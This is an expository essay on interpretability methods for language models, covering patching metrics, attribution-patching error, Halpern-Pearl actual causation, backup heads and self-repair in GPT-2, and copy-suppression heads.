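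Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had not used noise much recently, but several papers from 2026 still do. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* examined the text that its noisy runs produced, and in 6 of 10 test cases found repeated characters, fragments of code or HTML tags. This can distort results when researchers express an effect as a share of the gap between the two original runs:

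recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, 1 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, so the recovery is one half. If noise lowers the corrupted value to −1 and the patched value stays at 2, the recovery rises to three quarters, even though the patched model is no better at the task. The study repeated its main measurements with neutral words in place of noise and reports that its conclusions about the structure of the mechanism did not change.

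The formula is also unstable when the corruption has little effect, because the denominator is close to zero. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses noise at the original strength and limits the influence of extreme values for this reason. Its output measure is the average of the possible first digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, so a patch can push the output past its value in the clean run and give a recovery above 1.

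Other recent work narrows the original finding about facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris with three differently worded prompts, and found peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20. This is only one fact, but it suggests that the location of a peak may depend on the wording of the prompt as much as on the fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and found recall spread over more layers and positions. The concentrated early site may therefore be typical only of models built like GPT-2.

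### What the measure changes

The claim that models recall facts at the end of a subject's name depends partly on the output measure. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect of feed-forward layers at the last subject token by their total effect at the middle subject tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by replacing tokens, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. When they used noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had a larger total effect than the last token when measured by logit difference.

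Measuring effects in probability tends to exaggerate such contrasts because of the shape of the softmax. Suppose the log-odds of the right answer are −3 in the corrupted run, a probability of about 0.05. A state that adds 1 to the log-odds raises the probability by 0.07, and a state that adds 4 raises it by 0.68. The second effect is four times the first in log-odds but more than nine times the first in probability, so the weaker state is barely visible on a heat map of probabilities.

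Probability can also fail to detect components that work against the behaviour, because it cannot fall below zero. After the second "John" had been replaced, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. A harmful head counted as detected only if it lowered the probability by at least 0.027, and one of the two negative name movers lowered it by only 0.022. In a further test with three unrelated names, the right name's probability fell to 0.0005, and the search missed both heads. Using the logit difference, which has no lower limit, still revealed them. Zhang and Nanda therefore advise against using probability.

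The logit difference can also mislead, since it rises whenever the rival token becomes less likely relative to the correct one. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that only damages the model can look like a success. For instance, if the corrupted run gives "Mary" a probability of 0.05 and "John" 0.80, the logit difference is −2.77. A patch that disrupts the model so badly that both probabilities drop to 0.01 raises the logit difference to zero. With a clean value of 2.77, a researcher would record a recovery of one half, even though the patch made "Mary" one fifth as likely.

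The two measures also help explain different things. If a head raises the logits of all names equally, it makes "Mary" more probable but leaves the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" unchanged. The head is therefore a cause of the model's writing "Mary" rather than a word that isn't a name, but it doesn't help explain why the model wrote "Mary" rather than "John". Both results are correct, as long as the researcher says which contrast the behaviour involves.

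KL divergence follows no particular behaviour. It measures how far a distribution P over the whole vocabulary is from the clean run's distribution:

KL = Σ P(clean, i) × ln[P(clean, i) / P(i)], with the sum running over all tokens i.

When the metric is KL divergence, the effect of a patch is how much closer it brings the model's output distribution to that of the clean run. A component can score highly by restoring the probabilities of words unrelated to the answer. KL divergence suits a researcher who wants to know which components matter to the output as a whole, but a component with a high score is not necessarily responsible for a particular behaviour.

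Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several measures, which takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when they disagree. Papers from 2026 still use different measures. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports the logit difference together with the log-probability of each of the two answers, which shows whether the right answer became more likely or the wrong one less likely. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how models count letters, rejects probability for measuring restoration because it decays rapidly once a token falls out of the top predictions. *Causality ≠ Invariance* still subtracts probabilities (see its row in the table).

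### Estimating a patch from its slope

Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for every component on every prompt, which becomes expensive in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. The researcher runs the model forward and then makes one backward pass, which gives the gradient of the output measure: the rate at which it changes as each activation changes slightly. Let M be the output measure, a the component's activation, and δ the change that would turn a into the comparison value. Then, as *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) sets it out,

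exact effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimated effect = δ · (gradient of M at a).

The estimate is exact if M changes linearly between the two values. Otherwise it can be far off, because it scales up the effect of a tiny change to the size of the real one. For example, the fifty small components together add 5 to the logit difference, and with them in place "is" has a probability of 0.924. At that point, the probability changes by 0.070 per unit of logit difference, so the estimated effect of removing all fifty is a drop of 0.35. The real drop is 0.85. The estimate is exact for the logit difference, which does change linearly in this example.

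In a real network, the layers between the component and the output also make the component's effect on the output nonlinear. *AtP* (2024) identifies two ways attribution patching can overlook components that matter. One occurs when an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token. A slight change then barely affects where the head attends, so the gradient is close to zero, but a full patch might redirect its attention completely. *AtP* proposes recomputing the head's attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after that.

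Estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated effects with exact ones for connections between components. The correlation was fairly weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. A connection's estimated effect could therefore exceed a threshold when its exact effect does not.

Work from 2026 tries to correct the estimates without patching every component exactly. *When Attribution Patching Lies* attributes most of the error to the curvature of M, which a further calculation can estimate, and a smaller part to higher-order terms. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2. If errors are usually this concentrated, researchers can estimate most effects from the gradient and use exact patching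 only for the few components with the largest errors.

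## Can a component be responsible when removing it changes nothing?

Exact patching avoids these estimation errors, but even an exact patch can show no effect for a component that helped to produce the behaviour. This happens when something else in the network would have produced the behaviour anyway. The difference p1 − p0 is then zero, so lowering the threshold doesn't help.

### Suzy and Billy

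The standard example comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. The rocks hit it at the same moment, and either would have shattered it alone. The bottle would still have shattered if one of them hadn't thrown, so by the counterfactual test neither throw caused it to shatter, even though there was no other cause. This is a case of overdetermination, in which two or more causes act together and each is sufficient for the effect without the others.

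Now suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle before Billy's gets there. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so her throw again fails the counterfactual test. But hardly anyone doubts that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't. This is called preemption, where one cause produces the effect and stops a backup from producing it.

### Two heads, one output

Both cases fit into a model with two attention heads. Their activations, a1 and a2, are 1 when a head is on and 0 when it is off, and removing a head means setting it to 0. The logit of the behaviour B, measured against a single rival, is

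−2 + 5 × max(a1, a2).

The logit is 3 if at least one head is on, which gives B a probability of 0.953. If both heads are off, the logit is −2 and the probability is 0.119. In the overdetermination case, the prompt switches on both heads. In the preemption case, the prompt switches on head 1, and head 2 switches on only when head 1 is off.

| Intervention | Overdetermination | Preemption |
|---|---|---|
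| None | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Remove head 1 | 0.953 | 0.953 (head 2 switches on) |
| Remove head 2 | 0.953 | 0.953 (it was already off) |
| Remove both | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Remove head 1 and hold head 2 at its actual value | 0.953 (head 2 stays on) | 0.119 (head 2 stays off) |

The two columns match when we remove either head alone or both together, and differ only in the last row. If we stop head 2 from responding, removing head 1 lowers the probability by 0.83, which shows that head 1 was responsible for the behaviour on this run. The same reasoning explains why we judge that Suzy's throw broke the bottle. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break.

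### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl built a general definition of actual causation on the idea of holding facts fixed. They published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) made it simpler and stricter. The definition applies to variables linked by equations that contain no loops. It therefore applies to a forward pass, where the activations are the variables, the layers supply the equations, and the prompt provides the starting values. The effect must either happen or not, so we assume greedy decoding, under which B occurs whenever its logit is above zero.

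In the 2015 version, a set of variables X having the values x is an actual cause of B if three conditions hold.

1. X does have the values x, and B does occur.
2. There are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables, such that B would not occur if we set X to x′ and held W at the values it actually had.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The second condition is the counterfactual test, but it allows other variables to be frozen. W can be empty, so anything that passes the simple test is still a cause. If W isn't empty, its variables act as witnesses, because freezing them reveals a dependence that compensation would otherwise hide. The third condition excludes irrelevant additions. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause.

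In the preemption case, head 1 is a cause. It was on and B occurred, and if we hold head 2 at its actual value of 0 and switch head 1 off, the logit drops to −2 and B doesn't occur. Head 2 is not a cause, since switching it on leaves the logit at 3. It also can't be part of a larger cause that includes head 1, because head 1 meets the conditions alone.

In the overdetermination case, neither head is a cause by itself. If we switch off head 1, the only other variable we can freeze is head 2, and B still occurs when head 2 keeps its actual value. Switching off both heads prevents B, so the pair is the cause, and each head is what Halpern calls part of a cause. He gets the same result for a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist's match would each have started alone. If the fire had needed both, each would have been a cause rather than part of one.

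The earlier versions also let us set other variables to values they did not have. We could then switch off head 2, observe that B now depends on head 1, and call head 1 a cause. But this freedom also counts some things as causes that aren't. Suppose one person loads a second person's gun, the second person doesn't shoot, and a third person kills the prisoner with a different gun. The 2001 version counts loading the unused gun as a cause of death, because the death would depend on it if the second person had fired and the third had not. Networks have similar cases, such as a head that writes information no later component uses on the present run. Restricting W to its actual values excludes these cases.

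### How the verdict depends on the model

The definition applies to a model of the situation, and a more detailed model can turn part of a cause into a cause. Suppose that three neurons read the two overdetermining heads. One responds when only head 1 is on, one when only head 2 is on, and one when both are on. Any one of these neurons is enough to produce B. In the actual run, both heads are on, so only the third neuron is active. If we hold the other two at zero and switch off head 1, no neuron is active and B does not occur, so head 1 is now a cause by itself. The same is true of head 2. Halpern gives the same construction for the forest fire and considers the result correct, since someone who includes such variables presumably cares how the fire came about. A researcher who studies only heads and one who also studies neurons can therefore reach different verdicts about the same head.

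The comparison values matter too. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes a victim who receives half a lethal dose of poison from Jane and a full dose from Julie. If Julie could have given nothing, her dose passes the simple test, and Jane's is not part of any cause. If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, changing her dose alone would still leave the victim with a full one, so the cause is both doses together. Dyrkolbotn objects that Jane's role shouldn't depend on what Julie might have done instead.

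The same problem arises in patching, where the comparison value chosen for one head can change whether another head counts as part of a cause. Suppose two heads have activations of 0.5 and 1, and B occurs when they add up to at least 1. If a researcher removes heads by setting them to zero, head 2 is the only cause. If the researcher instead replaces head 2's activation with its average, say 0.5, head 1 becomes part of a cause.

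Dyrkolbotn proposes treating causes as contributions, and calling a possible cause preempted only when there is independent evidence that it was. Researchers can find such evidence in a network. If removing a head doesn't change the network's behaviour, they can check whether the head was adding anything to the residual stream before it was removed, and whether other heads changed their output afterwards.

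Freezing a backup also forces the network into a state it would never reach by itself, since head 2 always switches on when head 1 is off. Halpern discusses a railway example with this feature. An engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin further on. If we hold fixed that the train did not take the left-hand track, flipping the switch counts as a cause of the train's arrival, which seems wrong. Halpern appeals to normality, because a train that stays off the left-hand track even though the switch points that way is less normal than what actually happened.

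That answer is awkward for networks, because the preempting head and its backup have almost the same structure as the switch and the tracks. If head 1 only selected which of two later components copies a name, it would pass the test with a witness just as easily as a head that copies the name itself. To tell the two kinds of head apart, a researcher has to find out what the head contributes, as well as what happens when it is removed.

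The definition also needs an extension for sampled text, where removing a component changes the probability of B without settling whether it occurs. Luke Fenton-Glynn, who wrote "Deterministic Chance" as Luke Glynn, proposed a probabilistic version of Halpern and Pearl's definition in 2017. Roughly, it asks whether the effect would have been less probable without the cause, instead of whether it would have failed to occur. In our notation, the simplest change of this kind leaves the criterion p1 − p0 > t as it is and redefines p0:

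p0 = P(B | x, do(C = c′, W = w)), where w is the actual value of W.

In the preemption case, using head 2 as the witness lowers p0 from 0.953 to 0.119. When the behaviour is overdetermined, C has to be the pair of heads.

### Degrees of responsibility

If two heads are each part of a cause, we may want to say how responsible each one is. Chockler and Halpern define a degree of responsibility, the quantity that they average over an agent's beliefs to get blame. If something isn't a cause, its degree is zero. Otherwise it is

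1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables we must change before the effect depends on the cause. Their definition builds on the 2001 version, which allows such changes. In an 11–0 election, five other votes must switch before a single vote becomes decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, every vote for the winner is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

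Each of the two overdetermining heads has a degree of 1/2, since we must switch off one head before B depends on the other. Fifty small components each add 0.1 to the logit difference in favour of "is". If the software breaks ties in favour of "is", we must remove 25 of the others before removing a given component makes the model write "are", so each component has a degree of 1/26. These fifty degrees add up to almost 2, so they are not shares of a whole. They also don't measure the size of a contribution, because k counts only the number of changes needed.

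The measure is less clear for preemption. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of 1/2 and Billy a degree of 0, reasoning that whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy only after we change one thing, Billy's throw. But read literally, their definition seems to give Suzy a degree of 1. We can hold fixed that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, which doesn't count as a change because it is what happened. The literal reading suits the two-head model better because it gives 1 to a head that produced the behaviour alone and 1/2 to a head that produced it together with another.

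### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found something close to preemption in GPT-2 small's circuit for completing the sentence about John and Mary, a task called indirect object identification. When they removed the three name movers, other heads took over. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wang's team identified eight of these backup name movers by their direct effect on the logit difference after the removal, using a threshold of 2%, and that only four behaved much like the originals.

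In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported that removing an entire layer can make later layers compensate. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew its severed heads. "Self-repair" is now the general term for this kind of compensation.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how complete the compensation is in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing all three name movers from GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference between the right name and the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

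These heads don't match either of Hall's cases exactly. The backups were already contributing slightly before anyone removed the name movers, whereas Billy's rock never hits the bottle. The compensation was also incomplete, so removing the name movers had a small effect.

Some self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup. A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each component processes it. Removing one head's output changes the size of the stream, so the rescaling changes the weight of everything that remains. Gong and colleagues tested for this by fixing the rescaling at its values from the clean run. The known backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so the heads themselves account for most of the takeover in this circuit.

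### What a search one component at a time misses

Mueller argues that redundancy systematically biases interpretability research. A search that removes one component at a time can miss every member of an OR gate. Researchers can prune or distil networks without losing much performance, which suggests that networks contain a lot of redundancy. Mueller adds that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, the search would miss particular mechanisms rather than a random sample, which matters even to someone willing to miss a few components to keep the search manageable.

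He also considers the objection that the problem concerns all-or-nothing causes, whereas effects in a network are continuous. Measuring effects on a continuous scale does make partial causes easier to detect. But researchers usually then apply a threshold to decide which components to include, which makes the verdicts all-or-nothing again.

He writes that in preemption, simple ablation would find the primary component and miss only the backup, which would stay hidden until the primary was gone. This is false in the two-head model, where removing head 1 leaves the probability at 0.953. If the backup compensates fully, simple ablation misses both components. The claim holds only when compensation is partial and the researcher's threshold is low enough. Suppose head 2 switches on at only 0.8 when head 1 is removed. The logit then falls to 2 and the probability to 0.881, a drop of 0.07. A researcher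 using a threshold of 0.10 would miss head 1, although its effect with head 2 held off is 0.83. GPT-2's name movers are similar, since removing all three lowers the logit difference by only 11%. Gong and colleagues say that scores from an intact model can underestimate both the primary component and its backup.

In 2024, Mueller wrote that researchers had shown overdetermination to be possible in language models and had found plenty of redundancy, but had not yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large model. He expected that several causes of one effect would usually add up, as the fifty small components do, so each would have a measurable effect of its own.

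Later work gives some support to both sides. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* sorted the connections in GPT-2's name-completion circuit into AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates, which sum their inputs. The OR gates usually join components in nearby layers, while the AND gates nearly always combine inputs with different functions. The ADDER gates span the longest distances and draw mostly on feed-forward layers. The OR gates are the kind of structure Mueller was looking for, but an OR gate at one component does not make the model's final output overdetermined. The circuit also comes from a small model, so his caution about large models still applies.

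### Interaction effects

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* explains in general terms why a noising test can miss important components. Researchers tend to treat the result of a patch as belonging to the patched component. But the result also depends on what the rest of the network is doing at the time, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues separate out this dependence, which they call interaction. If Y is the output measure, then

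interaction = Y(all clean) − Y(only the component clean) − Y(all but the component clean) + Y(all corrupted)

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction.

For head 1 in the overdetermination case, with the logit as the measure, the four values are 3, 3, 3 and −2. The interaction is 3 − 3 − 3 − 2 = −5. Denoising head 1 raises the logit from −2 to 3, an effect of 5. Adding the interaction to this gives a noising effect of 5 − 5 = 0. In an AND gate, where B needs both heads, the interaction is +5, the denoising effect is 0 and the noising effect is 5.

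The same cancellation occurs in GPT-2 small. One of its name movers, head 9 in layer 9, has a denoising effect of 2.575 and an interaction of −2.281, which leaves a noising effect of 0.294. It ranks first among the model's 144 heads by denoising but twelfth by noising. The four backup heads that behave like name movers fall further, from 4th to 12th place by denoising to between 15th and 128th by noising.

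Ranking heads by denoising instead would miss other heads in the circuit. Nine of the circuit's heads detect the repeated name or pass on where it occurred. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26 (the size of the known circuit), but denoising ranks only one of them there. The corrupted prompts in this experiment use three different names, so restoring a head that helps to detect repetition achieves nothing.

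How much the choice matters depends on the prompts. For GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, where clean and corrupted prompts differ by one word, the two rankings of heads have a correlation of 0.996. On name completion with three unrelated names, the correlation is 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it is 0.15. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove that the interaction disappears if the later layers respond linearly to the change, and that its possible size shrinks as the clean and corrupted activations get closer. Very similar prompts reduce the interaction but can also hide components. When the corrupted prompts only swap the two names, the rankings nearly agree, but four heads that help detect the repetition drop out of noising's top 26.

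This result also complicates Mueller's suggestion to develop better methods on toy models with redundancy built in. Many benchmarks use small transformers that researchers compile from simple programs rather than train. Of 129 such programs, 99 showed essentially no interaction for any component. A method that finds every relevant component in these transformers could therefore still fail on a trained model.

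A negative interaction doesn't show which other components a head overlaps with. To find out, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues removed the name movers as a group and measured each backup again. Three of the four backups that behave like name movers had about the same effect as before, so they were not compensating for the missing heads. Another documented backup's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, as we would expect of a true backup. Yet another went from harming the model's performance (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). "Backup head" thus covers several relationships, and preemption describes only some of them.

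### Finding a backup by removing the primary

Gong and colleagues make this kind of second measurement the basis of a search. They prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in an intact model: both can have the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when removed. Head 2 in the preemption case illustrates the problem, since removing it alone does nothing. After head 1 is gone, however, removing head 2 lowers the logit by 5. Their method, conditional co-ablation, scores each component by how much its effect grows:

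score = (size of its effect after the primary components are gone) − (size of its effect in the intact model).

The method measures effects on the model's entire output distribution, so it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Starting from the three name movers, it ranked the other heads of GPT-2 small, and the ranking was scored on how high it placed the eight documented backups. A score of 1 means that every backup outranks every non-backup head in the ranking, and 0.5 is chance. The method scored 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model.

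Any serious damage might make other heads more important, so they also looked for sets of three heads whose removal disturbs the model about as much as removing the name movers does. They tried 5,000 random sets and kept the 16 closest matches. With these as the starting point, the score fell to 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

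The most direct evidence of preemption comes from a further test, in which Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the eight documented backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by 0.57 more than under ordinary removal. The measured effect of the name movers is therefore about 0.85 when these backups cannot respond, three times the 0.28 found by ordinary removal. This is in effect Halpern's second condition, with the backups as witnesses and a continuous measure instead of a yes-or-no outcome. But the logit difference would still average about 1.7, so the model would still favour "Mary" over "John" on a typical prompt. Holding these eight heads fixed shows that the name movers contributed much more than ordinary removal suggested, but not that the choice of name depended on them.

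The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with how much each component repairs after a removal, in 12 tests covering four kinds of mechanism. The two measures agreed in direction in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also has to start with a known set of primary components. If a backup has hidden the primary completely, a researcher may have no reason to include the primary in that set.

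### Averaging over witnesses

*Slaying the Hydra* tries to avoid the need for a known starting point. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues define the effect of a set of components M, given a set of witnesses W, as

effect of M given W = Y(clean prompt; M clean, W clean) − Y(clean prompt; M corrupted, W clean).

The witnesses W are components downstream of M, and everything outside M and W recomputes as usual. Since researchers rarely know which witnesses to choose, the method averages the results over many random combinations of M and W. This average is called the witness-integrated set effect. The paper also defines a denoising version, which starts from the corrupted prompt and holds the witnesses at their corrupted values.

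The two-head model shows why the method varies both sets. In the preemption case, if half the draws hold head 2 fixed, removing head 1 changes the logit by 2.5 on average instead of 0. In the overdetermination case, witnesses don't help, because head 2's actual value is enough to sustain B. Only the draws that patch both heads show an effect. Halpern's definition also handles preemption with a witness and overdetermination with a joint cause, but it requires the cause to be minimal. The average has no such condition, so a head that contributes nothing can share credit for the effect of a set that includes it. To score one head, the method compares sets of the same size with and without that head.

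Using witnesses reverses the ranking of the name movers in GPT-2's name-completion circuit. In ordinary noising, the backup name movers have an effect of 0.74 and the primary name movers only 0.14, which is like concluding that Billy broke the bottle. With witnesses, the backups have an effect of 0.60 and the primaries 1.16. This second ranking matches what Wang and colleagues concluded from removing groups of heads by hand.

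Random draws are too slow for large models, so the paper adds a learning method, JuntaLearner, that gradually favours the sets with the largest effects. It begins with large sets, which can reveal joint effects, and moves to smaller ones to tell their members apart. On all three models tested, starting with large sets gave circuits that did better on each of the paper's three scores than training on single heads throughout. Holding all the available witnesses fixed, however, lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it improved the score for how specific a circuit is to its task but lowered the other two. The default settings for all three models use no witnesses.

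Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues leave the reason open. One possibility is that freezing every later head blocks the removed head's own effect as well as the compensation. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2, for example, act through the name movers. If we hold the name movers at their clean values, removing an S-inhibition head will change very little, so the head will look irrelevant even though it matters. Halpern's definition avoids this problem because it requires only that some choice of W reveal the dependence. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, too many to try every choice, so the method averages over random ones.

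## Can a component that lowers the probability be responsible?

A primary head with a backup pushes towards the behaviour, even if removing it changes nothing. Other components make a behaviour less likely on balance, but the behaviour occurs anyway. For such a component, p1 − p0 is negative, so it fails the probability-raising criterion at any threshold of zero or above. Philosophers disagree about whether something that lowers the probability of an event can still be a cause of it.

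### The deflected golf ball

The standard case comes from Deborah Rosen, and both Suppes and Wesley Salmon discussed it. In the version in Hitchcock's *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*, a golfer slices her shot well to the right of the hole. The slice makes a hole-in-one less likely, but the ball bounces off a tree trunk at just the right angle and drops into the cup. *Do causes raise the chances of effects?* (Beebee 1998) uses a version in which the shot is good, a squirrel kicks the ball away from the cup, and a branch then deflects it in. Some philosophers judge that the kick caused the hole-in-one, others say that the ball went in despite the kick, and others accept both descriptions.

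One reply is to describe the events in more detail. A kick with exactly that force and direction, towards that branch, may have made a hole-in-one very likely. Weinberger points out in *Path-Specific Effects* that there may be no such description if the bounce was irreducibly random. The reply doesn't help with a network either, because researchers already compute p1 from the exact activation.

A component that lowers the probability of a behaviour can still raise the probability of a specific form of it. For example, a component might lower the probability of a refusal beginning "I can't" from 0.50 to 0.20 and raise that of one beginning "I'm sorry" from 0.10 to 0.30. The total probability of a refusal then falls from 0.60 to 0.50. If the model writes "I'm sorry", the component helped to cause that wording, but it doesn't follow that it helped to cause the refusal.

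Hitchcock prefers to specify the alternative with which a cause is compared. The golfer's slice made a hole-in-one more likely than not swinging at all would have, so it was a cause relative to that alternative. But it made a hole-in-one less likely than a square hit would have, and relative to that alternative the ball went in despite the slice. He thinks neither comparison is the objectively correct one, which explains why both descriptions can sound true. Whether a network component counts as a cause likewise depends on the comparison value. If B has a probability of 0.25 with a head's actual activation, 0.05 with the head set to zero and 0.40 with the head set to its average, the head is a cause of B relative to zero but not relative to the average.

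Elliott Sober instead separated claims about what a kind of event tends to cause from claims about what a particular event caused. On his view, kicks of this sort tend to prevent holes-in-one, but this particular kick caused one. Hitchcock finds it hard to accept that the two relations are independent, since whether one event caused another surely has a lot to do with what such events tend to cause.

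In a companion example, someone sprays a healthy plant with weedkiller, which lowers its chance of survival, and the plant survives. Nobody thinks the spraying caused it to survive. *Causal Factors, Inference and Explanation* uses the golf ball and the plant to argue that cases with the same probabilistic structure can differ in what caused what. If p1 and p0 are the same in both cases but the verdicts should differ, no threshold can give the right verdict in both, whichever measure we apply it to.

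The two cases do differ in their intermediate steps. The kick made the ball more likely to hit the branch, and once the ball was off course, hitting the branch made it more likely to go in. The weedkiller did nothing that helped the plant in this way. Lewis's theory applies the test to each step in a chain, so it can count the kick as a cause.

### Helping by one path and hindering by another

A cause can act along several paths. In an example from Hesslow that Weinberger discusses, birth control pills produce a chemical in the blood that raises the risk of thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis. Hitchcock (2001) argued in *A Tale of Two Effects* that a cause's net effect and its effect along one path are different concepts. The pills' net effect may be to prevent thrombosis, even though they promote it through the chemical. We can't easily say whether the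 pills "cause" thrombosis until we know which effect the question is about.

To isolate one path, we have to stop the other from responding. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected to holding intermediate events fixed. In an example he gave with Sober, your call makes my phone ring, and I answer. If we hold the ringing fixed, your call makes no difference to whether I answer, which is the wrong result. Weinberger avoids this by fixing only what lies on the other paths. Following Pearl, he defines a path-specific effect as the change a cause would produce if only that path transmitted it. Path patching isolates a path in a neural network in the same way.

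A component might add 2.0 to the log-odds of B directly and also switch on a later head that subtracts 2.5. With neither contribution, the log-odds are 1.5. A researcher can use patching to produce all four combinations of the two contributions, with each present or absent.

| Direct contribution | Later head | Log-odds of B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | On | 1.0 | 0.73 (actual run) |
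| Absent | Off | 1.5 | 0.82 (component removed) |
| Present | Off | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| Absent | On | −1.0 | 0.27 |

The net effect is 0.73 − 0.82 = −0.09. The effect of the direct path depends on whether we hold the later head off or on. If we keep it off, as it would be without the component, the direct contribution raises the probability from 0.82 to 0.97. Weinberger calls this increase the sufficient effect of the path. If we keep the later head on, as it actually was, removing the direct contribution lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27. He calls this drop of 0.46 the necessary effect.

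The net effect equals the sufficient effect of one path plus the necessary effect of the other, so these figures don't simply add up. Here the direct path contributes 0.15 and the path through the later head contributes 0.73 − 0.97 = −0.24, for a net effect of −0.09. In log-odds, the effects of the two paths do add up, giving 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5 whichever path we measure first.

The theories of causation disagree about this component.

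| Theory | What it compares | Is the component a cause of B? |
|---|---|---|
| Suppes, Mellor | 0.73 with the component, 0.82 without | No |
| Woodward | Whether any intervention on the component changes the probability | Yes, because lowering it counts |
| Lewis, step by step | 0.73 with the direct contribution, 0.27 without it | Yes, if a factor of 2.7 is large enough |
| Hitchcock, net and path effects | Both comparisons | It promotes B directly and hinders it on balance |

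Under greedy decoding with a single rival token, the model writes B whenever the log-odds are above zero, so it writes B with or without the component. But if we hold the later head on and remove the direct contribution, the log-odds fall to −1.0 and the model writes the rival. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, would call the direct route "active". In his theory, which assumes determinism, one event causes another if an active route connects them. The component is also a cause under Halpern's definition, with the later head as the witness.

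A developer who wants to know what will happen if she deletes the component needs the net effect. For someone explaining an output the network has produced, the necessary effect of the direct path is more useful, because that effect is measured from the state the network was actually in. In the pill example, Weinberger similarly applies necessary effects to a woman who has taken the pill and sufficient effects to one who has not.

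Counting paths can let a component pass too easily. An attention head's output reaches many later components, and at least one of them will probably help the behaviour a little. Hitchcock mentions that we could require the dependence along a route to be "substantial", which brings back the problem of choosing a threshold.

### Heads that push against the right answer

Some heads in real networks mainly lower probabilities, including the two negative name movers in the circuit for the sentence about John and Mary. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these two, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, on ordinary web text as well as on this task.

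McDougall and colleagues found that the attention head's main role is to stop the model from repeating itself. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", a word already in the text. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". They call this copy suppression.

The 5% of completions on which the head had the greatest effect accounted for half of its total reduction in the model's prediction error. In a sample of these, 80% met three conditions: the model was already predicting a word from earlier in the text, the head attended strongly to that word, and the word was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

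According to an analysis of the head's weights, attending to a token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most for 84.7% of the vocabulary. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head attends most to the token that the model is predicting, although this second calculation uses idealised inputs that don't fully match how the head works on real text.

Finally, they removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. It moved 23.1% as far as when they replaced the head's direct contribution with its average, so they credit copy suppression with 76.9% of the head's effect. They did not explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly, or why training produces such heads.

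The head's responsibility depends on which output we ask about. Suppose that after "All's fair in love and", the model without the head gives "love" a probability of 0.50, "war" 0.30 and all other words 0.20. If the head subtracts 2 from the logit of "love", the probabilities become 0.12, 0.53 and 0.35. The head is then a cause of "war" by every test we have used, because it raises the probability of "war" by 0.23 and, under greedy decoding, changes the next word from "love" to "war". It does this without adding anything to the logit of "war".

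In the sentence about John and Mary, the model is about to copy the right word. Suppose the logit difference in favour of "Mary" is 3 without the head and 2 with it, so the head lowers the probability of "Mary" from 0.95 to 0.88. If the model writes "Mary", it does so despite the head, which is responsible for the model's lower confidence but not for the answer. If "John" is sampled instead, the head has raised the probability of that word from 0.05 to 0.12, and it is at least as likely as not to have been necessary for the mistake.

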